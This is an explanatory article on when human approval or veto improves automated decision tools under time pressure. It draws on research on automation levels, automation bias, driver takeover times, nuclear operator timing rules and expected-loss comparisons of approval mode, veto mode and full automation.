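# Human oversight of fully automated and semi-automated decision tools when time is short

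## What is the difference between a fully automated and a semi-automated decision tool?

A decision tool is a device or program that takes in data about a situation and either helps a person decide what to do or decides without one. Some are familiar, such as public defibrillators that read a heart rhythm and determine whether a shock would help, or the automatic emergency brakes in new cars. Trained crews operate others, such as the batteries that shoot down incoming missiles.

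A *fully automated tool* detects, decides and acts without a person making any decision in between. A *semi-automated tool* proposes or prepares an action, and a person approves it, can stop it, or must take over. There is good reason to think a semi-automated tool is safer when the person has an afternoon to look into the matter, because they can catch mistakes. This advantage is much less clear when the action must come within seconds, or when requests arrive faster than the person can read them.

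The word "automation" covers both fully automated and semi-automated tools. The National Academies' *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) defines it as a device or system that takes over, partly or fully, a function that a human operator used to carry out. Partial automation is the harder of the two to define.

### Four stages of a decision

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split a decision into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing a response, and carrying the response out. A designer can automate any of these and leave the rest to a person. A smoke alarm gathers information and crudely analyses it, but leaves people to choose a response and carry it out. A sprinkler automates all four stages, since heat bursts a small glass bulb in the ceiling and releases the water. With a remote-controlled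 bomb-disposal robot, the operator judges the situation and chooses what to do, and the robot approaches the parcel to do it.

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) compared three degrees of automation in a laboratory task. In the task, 56 engineering students ran a simulated life-support system for a space capsule, in which valves stuck or leaked and sensors failed. Some students worked by hand, and the others had one of three aids. The first aid named the fault and left the student to plan and carry out the response. The second also listed the recommended actions, which the student then performed. The third named the fault, listed the actions and, once the student confirmed, carried them all out itself. All three aids diagnosed the fault automatically, but they handed the work over to the student at different points.

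Researchers call this the degree of automation. It rises when the machine takes on a later stage or does more of the work within a stage. For example, a bare warning light and an alarm that names the stuck valve both belong to the analysis stage, but the alarm leaves the operator less to work out. When time is short, the point between choosing an action and carrying it out matters most, because a person who steps in there can stop a mistake or delay a rescue.

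### Approval mode, veto mode, and action without a person

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. Their ten levels of automation, which run from manual to fully automated control, became the standard scale. In the version that Parasuraman and colleagues printed in 2000, the computer gives no help at level 1, offers a full set of options at level 2, narrows them to a few at level 3 and suggests one at level 4. At all four levels, the person carries out the action. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion only if the person approves. At level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts. From level 7 to level 10 it acts by itself, and the levels differ only in how much the person is told afterwards, from a full report to nothing.

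Three positions on the ladder are enough for decisions under time pressure. At level 5, *approval mode*, the tool acts only if a person agrees in time. Researchers call this "management by consent". At level 6, *veto mode*, the tool acts unless a person stops it in time, which researchers call "management by exception". A tool at level 7 or above is fully automated.

In an invented example, a firm runs a program that monitors traffic on its office network and can disconnect any single computer from the rest. At 2.14 in the morning, a computer in the accounts department starts rewriting thousands of files on a shared drive. The cause could be ransomware, which is malicious software that scrambles files so that criminals can sell the key back to the owner, or it could be a badly timed backup. The only analyst on duty is on the phone about something else.

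In approval mode, the program prepares to disconnect the computer and asks for her approval. If she agrees, the computer goes offline. If she does not answer, it stays online. A backup would then finish undisturbed, but ransomware would keep spreading through the shared drive, and the tool would in practice have given the firm no protection that night.

In veto mode, the program notifies the person overseeing it that it will disconnect the computer from the network in sixty seconds unless she presses a button to stop it. The delay gives any ransomware another minute to run. If the alarm is false and she doesn't respond, the disconnection interrupts a backup halfway, and the accounts department comes in to a computer with no network access.

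A fully automated tool disconnects the computer immediately and logs the action, without waiting for the operator to approve or veto it. She can still reconnect the computer when she reads the log, and if the activity that triggered the disconnection was only a backup, that repairs most of the damage. But unlike a veto, reconnecting comes after the action, and a later correction like this helps only if the action can be undone, which is not the case for a missile launch.

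The practical difference between the modes is what happens when the analyst doesn't answer. In approval mode the tool raises an alert but doesn't act, while in veto mode it acts after a minute, so an analyst who never answers has a fully automated tool with a one-minute delay. An analyst who agrees to everything without looking also has a fully automated tool, delayed by the time she takes to respond. The product's label may not show which mode it uses. A tool that "requires approval" but goes ahead after five minutes without an answer is in veto mode. A firm can also mix the modes, for example by letting the program cut off laptops by itself but requiring a person's approval to cut off the payroll server.

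A car that steers itself while the driver watches is a semi-automated tool that is hard to place on the ladder. It acts continuously without the driver's approval, which looks like level 7 or above, yet the driver has to take over when the system disengages or makes a mistake. In effect, the driver can veto its actions at any time, but gets no notice or countdown. If the driver does nothing, the car continues what it was doing.

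### How the person's check goes wrong

The analyst's answer is useful only if she looks before answering. Researchers use four terms for the ways people fail to look.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking the evidence oneself. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes the case of the UK Post Office, where people believed a faulty accounting system despite substantial evidence against it, and 736 sub-postmasters were wrongfully prosecuted for embezzlement.

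*Complacency* is too little monitoring of an automated system that is usually right. Kahn and colleagues quote an email by Jon McNeill, then president of Tesla, who had grown so comfortable testing the company's Autopilot that he drove past his exits while absorbed in emails and calls.

A *commission error* is doing something wrong because the tool recommended it. The analyst makes one if she approves the cut because of an alert marked "ransomware", when she could have seen from a glance at the schedule that the activity was a backup.

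An *omission error* is failing to act because the tool raised no alarm. She makes one if her screen stays green while a computer is infected, and she leaves that computer connected even though colleagues are calling about files they cannot open.

Automation bias and complacency overlap. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, write that wrong advice triggers automation bias and missing advice exposes complacency. Manzey and colleagues make a less clear distinction. Some people see evidence against the aid but still follow it, which is bias in the strict sense. Others never look at the evidence, and their behaviour is hard to tell from that of a complacent operator who has stopped monitoring the system. According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), complacency arises when people have several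 tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention, as they do for the analyst on the phone, so it is not simply laziness.

A person using a semi-automated tool can accept its mistakes or reject its correct output. An analyst who has seen forty false alarms in a week, for instance, may well reject the next one even though it is real. Kahn and colleagues include a case in which bias against the automation did the harm. With a fully automated tool, nobody is there to make either error at the moment of decision, but the tool's own mistakes take effect unchecked.

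### Safer than what?

To find out whether a person makes a tool safer, somebody has to compare three arrangements on the same cases: the person alone, the person with the tool, and the tool alone. Setting the first against the second shows whether the tool helps the person. Only the second against the third shows whether the person helps the tool, and that comparison is easy to leave out. The students with aids in the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues did better than the students who worked by hand, and with less effort. But no group consisted of the aid running by itself, so the result cannot tell us whether the students improved on the aid's decisions or only slowed them down. (The experimenters were after something else.)

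The comparison also has to count both needless and missed actions. A *needless action* is one that the tool takes or proposes when none was called for. A *missed action* is a failure to act, or to act in time, when action was called for. These terms describe outcomes, whereas commission and omission errors describe what a person did, so the two pairs do not match one for one. For example, an unbiased analyst who spends ten minutes checking carefully while files are being lost still produces a missed action.

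Some invented figures show why both counts matter. Suppose that 1,000 computers behave suspiciously over a year and 100 of them are infected.

| Arrangement | Infected computers cut off in time | Missed actions | Healthy computers cut off (needless actions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 60 | 40 | 10 |
| Person with the tool, in approval mode | 75 | 25 | 30 |
| Tool alone | 95 | 5 | 90 |

The choice depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Someone who counts only missed actions will let the tool run by itself, while someone who counts only needless actions will switch it off. Adding the two counts gives totals of 50, 55 and 95, which favours the person alone, but only if a missed infection harms the firm no more than a clerk losing a morning's work.

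How useful human oversight appears in an experiment also depends on how often the tool is wrong. The person overseeing it will probably look useful if the experimenter plants a wrong alert in every third trial, but can only add delay if the tool is never wrong. Neither result is a good guide to a workplace where the tool is wrong once in two hundred alerts, unless someone reweights the figures to match that rate.

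### What the two sides disagree about

People who want a person in the decision argue that tools fail in ways their designers did not foresee, and that a person often has information the tool lacks. The analyst may know that the accounts department moved its backup to the early morning last Friday, which no sensor on the network reports. Another argument is that people need to stay in practice. According to Manzey and colleagues, researchers have tended to assume that a medium degree of automation is the best compromise, because a person who still does part of the work also keeps track of the situation and keeps the skill to take over after a breakdown.

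Manzey and colleagues review mixed evidence on that assumption. In a 2002 experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, one group had an aid that acted unless they vetoed it, and another had an aid that only recommended actions. Contrary to the assumption, the first group coped better when the automation failed completely, apparently because they had spent more time checking its diagnoses. However, the two groups worked under different time pressure and practice had a strong effect, so Manzey and colleagues are reluctant to draw strong conclusions from the result.

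Critics of requiring human approval accept that tools make mistakes but doubt that the person catches them. Waiting for approval delays every decision, including the many that the tool got right. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described how automation was creating posts with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". People in these posts may be blamed for outcomes they had little practical chance of changing. Requiring approval can also do harm, because managers who believe that somebody is checking may accept a worse tool than they otherwise would. Kahn and colleagues share much of this view and conclude that a human in the loop (a person who takes part in the decision) cannot prevent every accident. They would still keep the person, and think the best chance of preventing accidents lies in properly calibrating technical and human fail-safes.

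Much of this disagreement is about two measurable rates. The first is how often the person catches the tool's errors in the time she has. The second is how often she spoils a correct result by refusing it or answering too late. If the ransomware needs forty seconds to get through the shared drive and she needs two minutes to read an alert, then in approval mode she will approve nearly every correct proposal too late, however careful she is.

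## How fast is too fast for a person to step in?

A decision comes too fast for a person when the steps she has to take last longer than the situation allows. What the situation allows is the *time budget*, the time between the first usable sign of a problem and the last moment at which action still helps. A person can step in only if

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act < time budget.

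In the ransomware example, the analyst has 40 seconds to step in but needs two minutes. Suppose she takes 20 seconds to notice the alert, 70 to understand it, 20 to decide and 10 to act. A louder alarm and a bigger button could save her at most 30 seconds, and the remaining 90 are still more than twice the time she has. The firm would have to give her an alert she can understand much faster, slow the ransomware down, or stop relying on her.

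The slowest step varies from job to job. A driver who hears a chime notices it almost at once and then needs time to grasp what the traffic is doing. A pilot whose autopilot fails without a warning may use up most of the available time before noticing anything. *Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019) reviews several decades of research on such failures. In a simulator study from 1968, Vreuls and colleagues made autopilots fail during the final approach to landing. Without a warning light, pilots took 7.15 seconds on average to notice an autopilot that was letting the aircraft drift, and 15.68 seconds to notice one that had stopped working. They never noticed 39 of 216 autopilots that had stopped working and 5 of 216 that were letting the aircraft drift. A warning light reduced the number of missed failures.

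### Why the average misleads

Suppose ten drivers each have 7 seconds to take over from an automated car before it reaches an obstacle. Nine take 2 seconds and the tenth takes 12. The tenth driver crashes, even though the average takeover time is 3 seconds, well below the 7 available.

The number that matters for safety is *r*, the share of cases in which the person answers in time (here 0.9). Because *r* measures only whether the answer came in time, a person who always presses "approve" within a second, without reading, has an *r* of 1.

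Real response times are lopsided in the same way as the invented ones, because they can't fall below zero but have hardly any upper limit. In another simulator study in Gawron's review, Beringer and Harris (1997) gave 24 pilots an attitude indicator (the instrument that shows whether the aircraft is level) that slowly became inaccurate. The quickest response came after 12.7 seconds and the slowest after 263.

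### How long drivers take

Most measurements of how quickly a person can step in come from drivers of automated cars. Researchers use *takeover time* to mean the time a person needs to resume control after the automation fails or signals them to take over. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. In a typical study, the participant sits in a driving simulator while the car drives itself. When the car signals for help or an obstacle appears, a computer records how long the participant takes to brake, steer or press a button.

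The studies gave 520 average takeover times, one for each group and condition. These ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and their mean was 2.72 seconds. Zhang and colleagues also report a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds, which measures the spread among these averages. To estimate how many drivers will be late, a designer needs the spread among individual drivers instead.

The same meta-analysis compared conditions within studies. Drivers who were holding a device such as a phone took 1.33 seconds longer on average to take over. Drivers responded about 1.4 seconds faster to a warning they could hear or feel than to one they could only see, though few studies tested this. They were also a second faster on their second takeover than on their first. This practice effect is a problem for the whole literature, because most of the studies tested the same people several times, whereas a driver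 on a real road may get her first takeover request after months of uneventful trips.

Drivers also took 1.35 seconds longer to take over when they had more time available. They apparently used the extra time to check their mirrors and settle into position, so takeover time partly measures how rushed drivers feel. Some of the studies found that drivers with little time responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard.

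Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) compared the meta-analysis with 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers. The manufacturers' average times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds, and the overall average was 1.14 seconds, less than half the figure from the experiments. An average reveals little about the slowest responses, on the road or in the laboratory, so it would be rash to conclude from these times that drivers are safer on the road than in a simulator, a question on which crash records are better evidence.

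Liang and colleagues also found that researchers recommend time budgets of 5 to 15 seconds, and that experiments most often use 7. The recommendations vary partly because the experiments differ in speed, traffic and what the driver was doing beforehand, and partly because researchers disagree about what counts as a good takeover. Zhang and colleagues decline to name a safe budget because accidents may come from extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep, and averages cannot show how often those occur.

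### From an average and a spread to *r*

A designer can estimate *r* from the average takeover time and the spread between drivers. In one experiment listed by Liang and colleagues, Li and colleagues (2018) had young drivers reading in light traffic when a sound and a visual signal prompted them to take over. They took 3.61 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.79 seconds.

The calculation needs an assumption about the shape of the distribution. A reasonable choice is the lognormal curve, which rises steeply on the fast side and has a long tail on the slow side. (Zhang and colleagues found that it fitted their study averages better than the symmetrical normal curve did. That it also fits individual drivers is an assumption.) With *m* for the average, *s* for the standard deviation and *T* for the time budget, the steps are:

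- σ² = ln(1 + *s*²/*m*²) = 0.220, so σ = 0.469
- μ = ln *m* − σ²/2 = 1.174
- *r* = Φ((ln *T* − μ)/σ), where Φ is the share of a normal curve that lies below the given value

For a budget of 7 seconds, the expression in brackets is 1.65 and *r* is 0.95, so one driver in twenty is late. For a budget of 10 seconds, it is 2.41 and *r* is 0.992, so eight drivers in a thousand are late. The average driver in this example has 3.4 seconds to spare under the 7-second budget, so a designer who considered only the average driver would see no reason to pay for longer-range sensors.

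The size of the tail also depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. With the symmetrical curve and the same average and spread, the 10-second budget would leave about two late drivers in ten thousand, some forty times fewer. Both curves may seem to fit data from a few dozen participants, because almost none of them are in the tail. An experiment with forty people therefore provides very little evidence about an event that happens once in a thousand takeovers.

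Takeover time can also mislead because it leaves out the manoeuvre that follows. In the review by Liang and colleagues, it ends at the driver's first deliberate input, which researchers usually define as turning the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal by more than 10 per cent. The car must still slow down or swerve. If that takes 2 seconds, a driver with a 7-second budget has only 5 seconds to take over, and *r* falls from 0.95 to 0.82, which means nearly one driver in five is too late.

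These values of *r* should not be used directly in a design. The drivers had no urgent reason to hurry, and would probably have been faster with an obstacle 7 seconds away. But published averages tend to leave out people who never responded, as Zhang and colleagues point out, and that makes drivers look quicker than they are. The published figures offer no good way to tell which error is larger.

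### The rule for nuclear operators

Nuclear engineers deal with the slow tail of human response times by not relying on people in the first part of an accident. For a fixed period after the accident begins, machines must perform every action the plant needs. Operators may act during this period, but the plant has to survive if they don't. Engineers may give "credit" for an operator's action, which means assuming in the safety analysis that the operator does something useful, only after the period ends. The 2015 text of Germany's safety requirements for nuclear power plants sets the period, as a rule, at thirty minutes.

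Thirty minutes is much longer than the seconds in the driving studies, but it has to leave time for a crew to misread its instruments, argue about what they mean and start again. The later edition of the German requirements, dated February 2022 and included in the handbook of the German reactor-safety organisation GRS, also guards against human error. A single human mistake in one of the plant's several layers of protection must not make the next layer ineffective.

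In the United States, the corresponding document is the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019, reaffirmed in 2024). It contains methods for identifying the manual actions that have a time limit, calculating how long each may take, and validating the result. According to the summary in GlobalSpec, a catalogue of technical standards, the 1994 edition gave criteria for determining whether an operator could be allowed to perform a safety action or a machine had to. The time intervals in these older editions were meant as minimum values for plant design, with a safety margin built in, and not as targets for how fast operators should work.

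The American regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), considered going further. In 1978 it opened an inquiry into whether plants should automate some of the urgent actions that they still left to operators. According to the NRC's *Item B-17*, its staff assumed in 1982 that automatic safety controls would fail about once in 10,000 demands. They assumed that trained operators would fail about once in 100 under the stress of the first period and once in 1,000 in the calmer period afterwards. On those figures, automatic controls would fail a hundred times less often than operators early in an accident and ten times less often later, though the staff acknowledged that the uncertainties in the analysis were very large.

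The NRC closed the inquiry in 2000 without requiring any new automation. Its staff concluded that better training, simulators modelled on each plant and clearer emergency procedures had dealt with the concern. In 1995, the commission's advisory committee on reactor safeguards had opposed settling the matter by adopting the 1994 standard, because nobody had made the standard's technical basis available for review. The committee repeated that complaint in *Proposed Resolution of Generic Issue B-17* (2000), but agreed that the inquiry could close. The principle of a protected period is well established, but the evidence for any particular number of minutes is harder to inspect.

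Risk alone cannot settle who should decide, because a person's final say is useful only if there is time to use it. German reactor designers rely on the machine for the first half hour of an accident precisely because so much is at stake. That rule is hard to reconcile with a common view about the oversight of AI, which recommends sorting decisions by risk. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) takes this view, proposing that a tool may handle routine work alone but in high-risk operations should only support a person, who makes the final decision. The paper also describes meaningful control as the ability to make informed choices "within adequate timeframes". By that definition, an operator with only ten seconds to act does not have meaningful control, so automating the response does not take it away.

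### When cases come too often

A reviewer can have plenty of time for each case and still answer too late, because other cases are ahead of it. The basic arithmetic is short:

reviewers needed = cases per hour × minutes per review ÷ 60.

Reviewers can fall behind even when they have enough time to handle any single alert. Suppose a tool produces 90 alerts an hour and a careful review takes 4 minutes. That makes 360 minutes of work every hour, enough to fully occupy six people. If the firm has four, they clear 60 alerts an hour and the other 30 pile up. After an eight-hour shift, 240 alerts are waiting, and a new one will wait four hours for its turn.

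The four reviewers can keep up if they cut each review to 2 minutes and 40 seconds. Then *r* recovers, but they do a third less checking, and a manager who sees only response times will think the problem is solved. They can instead take the newest alert first, but then at best they answer two thirds of the alerts promptly and never open the rest.

Even six reviewers would not be enough in practice, because alerts don't arrive at even intervals. Reviewers can't use quiet periods to get ahead, so a queue forms when many alerts arrive close together. The table covers the simplest case to calculate, in which one reviewer takes cases in order of arrival. It assumes that cases arrive at random and that reviews vary in length but average 4 minutes (in the standard queueing model, the times between arrivals and the review times both follow exponential distributions). Each case has a time budget of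 20 minutes.

| Cases per hour | Share of the hour she is busy | Average wait before the review starts | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40% | 2.7 minutes | 0.95 |
| 9 | 60% | 6 minutes | 0.86 |
| 12 | 80% | 16 minutes | 0.63 |
| 14 | 93% | 56 minutes | 0.28 |

In theory, she can handle 15 cases an hour. At 12, she still has a fifth of her time free, but more than a third of her answers already come too late. Raising the load to 14 more than triples the wait. Apart from any effect on trust, false alerts take up her time just as real ones do. If better software removed five false alerts from the 14, she would answer 86 per cent of the remaining nine cases in time, up from 28 per cent, without working any faster.

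### Slowing the machine down

The other way to satisfy the inequality is to increase the time budget. An automated car that detects an obstacle 200 metres ahead has 7.2 seconds at 100 kilometres an hour and 12 seconds at 60, so it can gain time by starting to slow down as it asks the driver to take over. Zhang and colleagues consider longer-range sensors more promising than new kinds of warning. But a request can come too early. Liang and colleagues cite research suggesting that drivers might mistake a very early request for a false alarm, and a driver who ignores the request doesn't benefit from the extra time.

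Designers of slower systems have similar options. In some of the reactors that the NRC studied, operators had to switch the emergency cooling to a different water supply before a storage tank ran dry. A larger tank would give them more time. A bank can hold a suspicious payment overnight, and a stock exchange can suspend trading when programs trade faster than anybody can follow. In each case, somebody controls the process and can accept the delay.

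Slowing a tool down does not give a person more time to step in when nature or an opponent sets the deadline. A cardiac arrest, an incoming missile or a network intrusion continues while a person reads the screen, so slowing the tool uses up the time available to respond. Some machines also cannot pause safely, even when their owners have complete control of them. A driver can usually pull over to work out what is wrong with a car, but an aircraft on final approach has to keep flying.

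## When is it safer to let the tool act than to ask a person first?

It is safer to let a tool act without asking a person when its unchecked mistakes do less harm, on average, than the person's late or wrong answers would. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, showed how to calculate whether a person or a machine should detect failures. The designer needs to know how often each misses a real failure, how often each raises a false alarm, how often failures happen, and how much benefit or harm follows from correct and incorrect decisions. The designer then picks whichever has the better average result over many cases (the expected value).

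If correct decisions cost nothing, the comparison comes down to one line for each candidate:

expected loss = chance of a failure × miss rate × cost of a miss + chance of no failure × false-alarm rate × cost of a false alarm.

At the invented firm with 1,000 suspicious computers, the person alone missed 40 infections and disconnected 10 healthy computers, while the tool alone missed 5 and disconnected 90. The tool therefore missed 35 fewer infections than the person alone but made 80 more needless disconnections, which is better overall if a missed infection does more than about 2.3 times as much harm as a needless disconnection. The person using the tool in approval mode missed 25 infections and disconnected 30 healthy computers. This is the best of the three arrangements when a missed infection does between 1.3 and 3 times as much harm. Above 3, the firm should let the tool act alone, and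 below 1.3 it should do without the tool.

These thresholds change a lot if infections are rarer. Suppose only 10 of the 1,000 computers have an infection and the error rates stay the same. The person alone would then miss 4 infections and needlessly disconnect 11 computers a year, while the tool would miss one infection every two years and needlessly disconnect 99 computers a year. A missed infection would have to do about 25 times as much harm as a needless disconnection before the tool became the better choice.

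### A formula for each mode

Sheridan and Parasuraman also offered their method as a basis for comparing modes of automation. The formulas below do this for approval mode and veto mode. They are a new derivation, not Sheridan and Parasuraman's own equations. They use eight quantities:

- *p*: the chance that a case calls for action
- *m*: the share of needed actions that the tool misses
- *f*: the share of harmless cases in which the tool proposes a needless action
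- *r*: the chance that the reviewer answers in time
- *c*: the share of needless actions that she stops when she does answer in time
- *w*: the share of needed actions that she wrongly stops when she answers in time
- *M*: the cost of a missed action
- *F*: the cost of a needless action

The expected loss per case is then:

- fully automated: *pmM* + (1 − *p*)*fF*
- veto mode: *p*[*m* + (1 − *m*)*rw*]*M* + (1 − *p*)*f*(1 − *rc*)*F*
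- approval mode: *p*[*m* + (1 − *m*)(1 − *r*(1 − *w*))]*M* + (1 − *p*)*fr*(1 − *c*)*F*

In veto mode, the tool's action goes ahead unless the reviewer stops it in time, while in approval mode it goes ahead only if she approves it in time. If she doesn't answer in time, needless actions go ahead in veto mode and needed ones are blocked in approval mode. In both modes, a needed action also fails to happen if the tool misses it or she wrongly rejects it, and a needless one goes ahead if she wrongly allows it.

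Suppose one case in ten needs action (*p* = 0.1). The tool misses 5 per cent of those (*m* = 0.05) and proposes a needless action in 2 per cent of the rest (*f* = 0.02), far less often than the tool in the last example. The reviewer answers 60 per cent of proposals in time (*r* = 0.6). When she does, she stops half of the needless actions (*c* = 0.5) and 5 per cent of the needed ones (*w* = 0.05). Each error of either kind causes a loss of 100. The first row of the table gives the results for these numbers, and each other row changes one of them. The last column shows the loss if the firm switches the tool off and nobody acts.

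| | Fully automated | Veto mode | Approval mode | Tool off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 2.30 | 2.05 | 5.13 | 10.0 |
| A needless action costs 1,000 | 18.5 | 13.4 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| She stops only 5% of needless actions | 2.30 | 2.53 | 5.61 | 10.0 |
| Only 1 case in 100 calls for action | 2.03 | 1.46 | 1.05 | 1.00 |

With the starting figures, veto mode is the safest, and approval mode causes more than twice as much harm as letting the tool act alone. About three quarters of the harm in approval mode comes from correct proposals that nobody answered in time.

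If the loss from a needless action is ten times as large, approval mode has the lowest expected loss, at 9.985. But switching the tool off gives an expected loss of 10 (last column), so the firm would be paying reviewers for almost no benefit.

The third row shows automation bias, where the reviewer accepts nearly everything the tool proposes. Veto mode then does more harm than full automation, because she still stops a few correct actions but hardly any needless ones. In the fourth row, about two thirds of the tool's proposals are wrong, and the tool isn't worth having even with a reviewer who catches half of the wrong ones.

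### What the choice depends on

To make the formulas easier to compare, let *A* = *p*(1 − *m*)*M* be the loss from ignoring every correct proposal, and *B* = (1 − *p*)*fF* the loss from carrying out every needless one. With the starting figures, *A* is 9.5 and *B* is 1.8.

Subtracting the loss in veto mode from the loss of the fully automated tool leaves *r*(*cB* − *wA*), so the reviewer helps if *cB* is larger than *wA* and does harm if it is smaller. Her speed changes only *r*, and so only the size of the benefit or harm. If she answers a tenth of the alerts in time, she does a tenth as much good or harm as if she answered them all. With the starting figures, she has to stop at least 26 per cent of needless actions to make up for the 5 per cent of needed actions she stops by mistake. Hiring more people to answer alerts faster won't help a firm whose reviewers fall below that mark.

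Approval mode and veto mode differ only when nobody answers, so the choice between them depends on whether it is better to carry out an unread proposal or to ignore it. The loss under approval mode is greater by (1 − *r*)(*A* − *B*), which includes neither *c* nor *w*. In the example, 84 per cent of proposals are correct, so acting without an answer is better as long as a needless action causes less than 5.3 times the loss of a missed one.

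Whether approval mode is safer than full automation can depend on how quickly the reviewer answers. With the starting figures, approval mode is safer only if she answers at least about 95 per cent of proposals in time. At that speed veto mode would be safer than either, so the threshold matters mainly to a firm that cannot use veto mode, perhaps because its rules forbid treating silence as consent.

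### Who should decide to reject a take-off?

The time available and the consequences of each choice can both change during a decision. *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) gives the example of an engine failing while an aircraft is speeding along the runway. The standard rule is to stop if the aircraft is below a decision speed, V1, and otherwise to take off and make an emergency landing. V1 varies with the aircraft's weight, runway length and other conditions. The rule is simple, but the pilot has only one or two seconds to recognise the alert, analyse the situation, decide, and pull back the throttles. A blown tyre or a bird strike can also look much like an engine failure.

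Inagaki (2005), in *Design of Human-Machine Interactions for Enhancing Comfort and Safety*, presents a mathematical model of a pilot's decision to continue or abort a take-off after an engine-failure alert. The sensor that triggers the alert can be wrong. The pilot may judge the alert true or false, correctly or not, or may hesitate. A hesitating pilot follows a policy of either trusting the alert and treating the engine as failed, or distrusting it and treating the engine as working. The model counts three kinds of loss. A pilot who wrongly continues has to dump fuel and make an emergency landing, one who wrongly stops has abandoned a good take-off, and one who brakes too late runs off the end of the runway.

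Inagaki then compared the expected losses of a pilot and an automated system for alerts at four points in the take-off run.

| When the alert comes | Who can start to brake before V1 | Who has the lower expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Far below V1 | Both | The pilot |
| A little below V1 | The automated system, and a pilot who does not hesitate | Either, depending on the situation |
| Almost at V1 | Only the automated system | Either, depending on the situation |
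| Closer still to V1 | Neither | The automated system |

Far below V1 the pilot does better, even though she may be slow or mistaken, presumably because she can recognise some false alerts while there is still plenty of runway. At the last point the right decision is always to continue. A pilot who hesitates and then trusts the alert will brake and overrun the runway, and an automated system that continues the takeoff avoids this. Based on this analysis, Inagaki argued in the original 2000 paper that authority should pass between the pilot and the machine as the situation changes, which researchers call *adaptive automation*.

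According to the model, the pilot could also stay in charge throughout if the display gave an instruction, "Go" or "Abort", instead of an "engine failure" message. That message means "stop" before V1 and "go" after it, and pilots sometimes misinterpret it. With the instruction displayed, the pilot's expected loss at the last point would equal the machine's. Inagaki, Takae and Moray tested this in a simulator of a two-engine aircraft in 1999. The new display helped people decide correctly, but some still overran the runway when they had full authority, while nobody did when the computer could take over and continue the take-off.

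That second result was close to guaranteed, because the computer took over when it calculated that a person could no longer brake in time. It is good evidence that people make this error even with a clear instruction, but weaker evidence that the computer should have the authority on a real runway, where a flock of birds might have damaged both engines and continuing the takeoff could be the worse choice.

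### Other tests of handing over control

Inagaki and Furukawa used a computer simulation to compare an alert alone with automatic braking. In their scenario, a driver is relying on adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the vehicle in front, when that vehicle suddenly brakes harder than the system can match. In one design, the car only alerts the driver to brake. In another, it also brakes by itself if the driver does not respond within a set time, and in a third, it brakes as soon as it gives the alert. Inagaki reports significantly more accidents with the alert alone than with either other design. The simulated drivers grew less attentive during long, uneventful trips, so the result shows the effect of inattention but not how common it is among real drivers.

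Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki (2001) simulated the emergency procedure for a burst steam-generator tube in a nuclear power plant to compare approval mode, veto mode and full automation. The procedure includes tasks such as closing a valve and checking that it has closed. Over many runs in which the reliability of people and machines varied, veto mode gave the shortest expected time to finish the procedure, and full automation put the least mental load on the operators. A designer could therefore justify either of these modes, depending on whether time or the crew's attention was scarcer.

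Inagaki reviews laboratory experiments with mixed results on whether the person or the computer should decide when automation takes over. Hancock and colleagues found in 1991 that people managed resources more efficiently when they chose for themselves when to switch it on. Harris and colleagues found in 1994 that people might do better if the computer made the switch when the workload could rise abruptly or unexpectedly. In an earlier experiment, the same group had found that tired people were less likely to turn the automation on even when they were supposed to. These results are fairly consistent if choosing is itself a task that people do well when they have attention to spare. In *Teaming With Technology*, Johnson (2025) combined studies from 2000 to 2025 and found that adaptive automation reliably reduced workload and moderately improved performance. Her meta-analysis covers industrial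 work in general, so it provides little evidence about decisions that must be made within a few seconds.

People also have to be willing to leave such a system switched on. Itoh, Inagaki and Moray (1999), in *Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety*, had people rate their trust in automation that could take safety actions without letting them intervene. Trust held steady when the automation was completely reliable and tended to fall when it was highly but not perfectly reliable. People also lost trust when they disagreed with the automation and it was right. This complicates the expected-value method, because operators can lose trust in a tool that is safer than they are, even if it makes few errors or none.

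The same three researchers returned to the subject in *Adaptive automation, trust, and self-confidence in fault management of time-critical tasks* (Moray, Inagaki and Itoh, 2000). Other researchers cite it to support letting a machine take control in highly critical situations without a person's order.

### How far the assumptions hold

The formulas treat the error rates as known, but some conclusions are more sensitive to a bad estimate than others. With the starting figures and equal costs, approval mode becomes safer than veto mode only if the tool proposes needless actions in more than 10 per cent of harmless cases, five times the assumed rate. The choice between veto mode and full automation is much more sensitive to this rate. If the true rate is 1 per cent instead of 2, the reviewer has fewer needless actions to stop but still blocks as many correct ones, and full automation becomes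 very slightly safer (1.40 against 1.42). A trial with 300 harmless cases would produce about three needless proposals at the lower rate and about six at the higher, so a firm could easily mistake one rate for the other.

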